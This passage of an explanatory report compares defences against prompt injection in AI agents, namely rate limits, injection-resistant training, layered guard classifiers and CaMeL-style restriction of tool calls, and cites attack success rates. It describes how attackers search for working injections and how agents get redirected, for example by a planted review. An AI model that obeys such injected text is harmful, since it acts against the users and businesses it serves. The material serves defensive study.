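If all three premises hold, a guard can delay a determined attacker but not stop them. The results above support all three for the models of 2025. A developer can try to make each premise false, though some ways of doing so work better than others.

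#### Rate limits

Limiting the number of tries weakens the first premise. More than half of the successful searches against Gemini with PIGuard took over 40 tries, so a limit of ten would have prevented most of them. A guard can also help enforce the limit. One flagged input is poor evidence of an attack, but ten from the same account in an hour are a good reason to suspend the account, even if the eleventh would have passed.

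This works against a shopper typing into the question box, but much less well against someone who sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes, because each victim sees only one attempt. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the target, as GPT-Red did before it attacked OpenAI's vending machine, but the copy has to closely match the target. Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in one agent program in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same underlying model, and only 102 of 456 (22%) still worked.

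#### Robust models

The second premise concerns the guard and the model together, and recent improvements in models have weakened it more than improvements in guards have. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist injection and tested it without a guard, using the search from *The Attacker Moves Second* with 800 tries per task. The search succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against SecAlign. The researchers judged their model about as secure as GPT-5.5.

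Their training differs from SecAlign's in two ways. It uses strong attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example. It also changes the model that serves as the reference for training. SecAlign's method keeps the new model close to how the undefended model responds to an injected input, which is often to obey. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's response to the same input with the injection removed:

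*P*_reference(*y* | injected input) = *P*_undefended(*y* | clean input)

Here *y* is a response. The model performed about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary ability.

Some other recent models did worse on the 15-attempt test in which Claude Opus 5 did so well. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 16.5% against Muse Spark and between 20.0% and 43.9% against the three versions of GPT-5.6. Schneier, a security researcher, considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

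Testing can't prove that no working injection exists. Willison (2026) made this point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and still advised against deploying agents where an attack could do irreversible damage. With 95% confidence, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, but that bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, not to those a more skilled attacker would make.

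#### Layered checks

Adding layers makes a working injection harder to find, which weakens the third premise. The size of this effect depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Guards trained on similar data may well be closer to the second case. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combinations of guards, but give no separate figures for these.

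Anthropic's results are more favourable. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in browser tasks from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. With the model's reasoning mode off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Over 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the breaches.

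A robust model also raises the cost. At a success rate of 8.8% within 800 tries, an attacker moving from task to task would spend about 8,300 tries on failed searches for every success:

0.912 × 800 / 0.088 ≈ 8,300

For SecAlign, the same calculation gives about 215. An attacker might find thousands of tries worthwhile for access to a company's bank account, but hardly for a favorable mention of a kettle.

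Guards still have a use. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of what Google found on the open web. Even this use depends on the material being screened. On legal contracts, Heimann and colleagues found that none of eleven injection classifiers was clearly better than a simple list of word patterns. The argument against guards holds when a guard is the main defence of an agent that can do serious harm, but it is much weaker when the guard is one layer around a robust model.

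### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Another approach is to accept that some injections will reach the model and restrict what they can achieve. CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Take the shopper who asks the shop's agent to summarise a kettle's reviews and email the result. A CaMeL agent would work roughly like this:

1. One model reads only the shopper's request and writes the plan: fetch the reviews, summarise them, and email the summary to the shopper.
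2. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary code carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

A planted review can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a tool call or change where the email is sent, however persuasive its wording. Nasr and colleagues left designs with this restriction out of their search because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

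CaMeL's defense makes an agent less flexible. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites CaMeL's original result of 77% of AgentDojo tasks solved, compared with 84% for an undefended system. On the 40 rewritten cases from Chang and colleagues, though, the CaMeL agent completed only about a quarter of users' tasks, while an agent with a DeBERTa classifier completed 40%. The classifier let through three attacks and CaMeL let through one, too small a difference to rank them on security. CaMeL has particular trouble when the agent's next step depends on outside text it hasn't read yet, as when a user asks it to follow an installation guide.

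CaMeL is also hard to fit to agents with a general-purpose command line. Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified gate on its principle and found no measurable drop in attack success on any of five models. They warn that this result doesn't carry over to the full CaMeL system. Their main measure may also have missed some of the gate's benefit, since the judge could count an agent as compromised for adopting the attacker's goal in its reasoning, even if the gate then blocked the command.

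Aljumaily and colleagues counted attempted and completed actions separately. Two open Qwen models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but a program that checked each action against the user's task let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. On the same fixed attacks, marking outside text and adding a language-model detector let it through in 12% and 0%, so the detector did better than the program on the larger model. The paper also reports that guards fail 100% of the time against a persistent attacker, but that figure comes from a simulation that assumes guards weaken with every try.

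The quality of the checking code also matters. Of 33 attack variants the researchers wrote, a simple list of permitted tools would have admitted 27, and basic checks on each tool's inputs would have admitted 18. Tying permissions to the user's task reduced this to one.

Harmful uses of permitted actions are still possible, such as a false statement in a report that the agent is supposed to write. In the shop's case, the code can ensure that the summary goes only to the shopper, but not that it recommends the right kettle. The shop still depends on the model to resist the injection, or on a guard that compares the summary with the reviews, to prevent a wrong recommendation.
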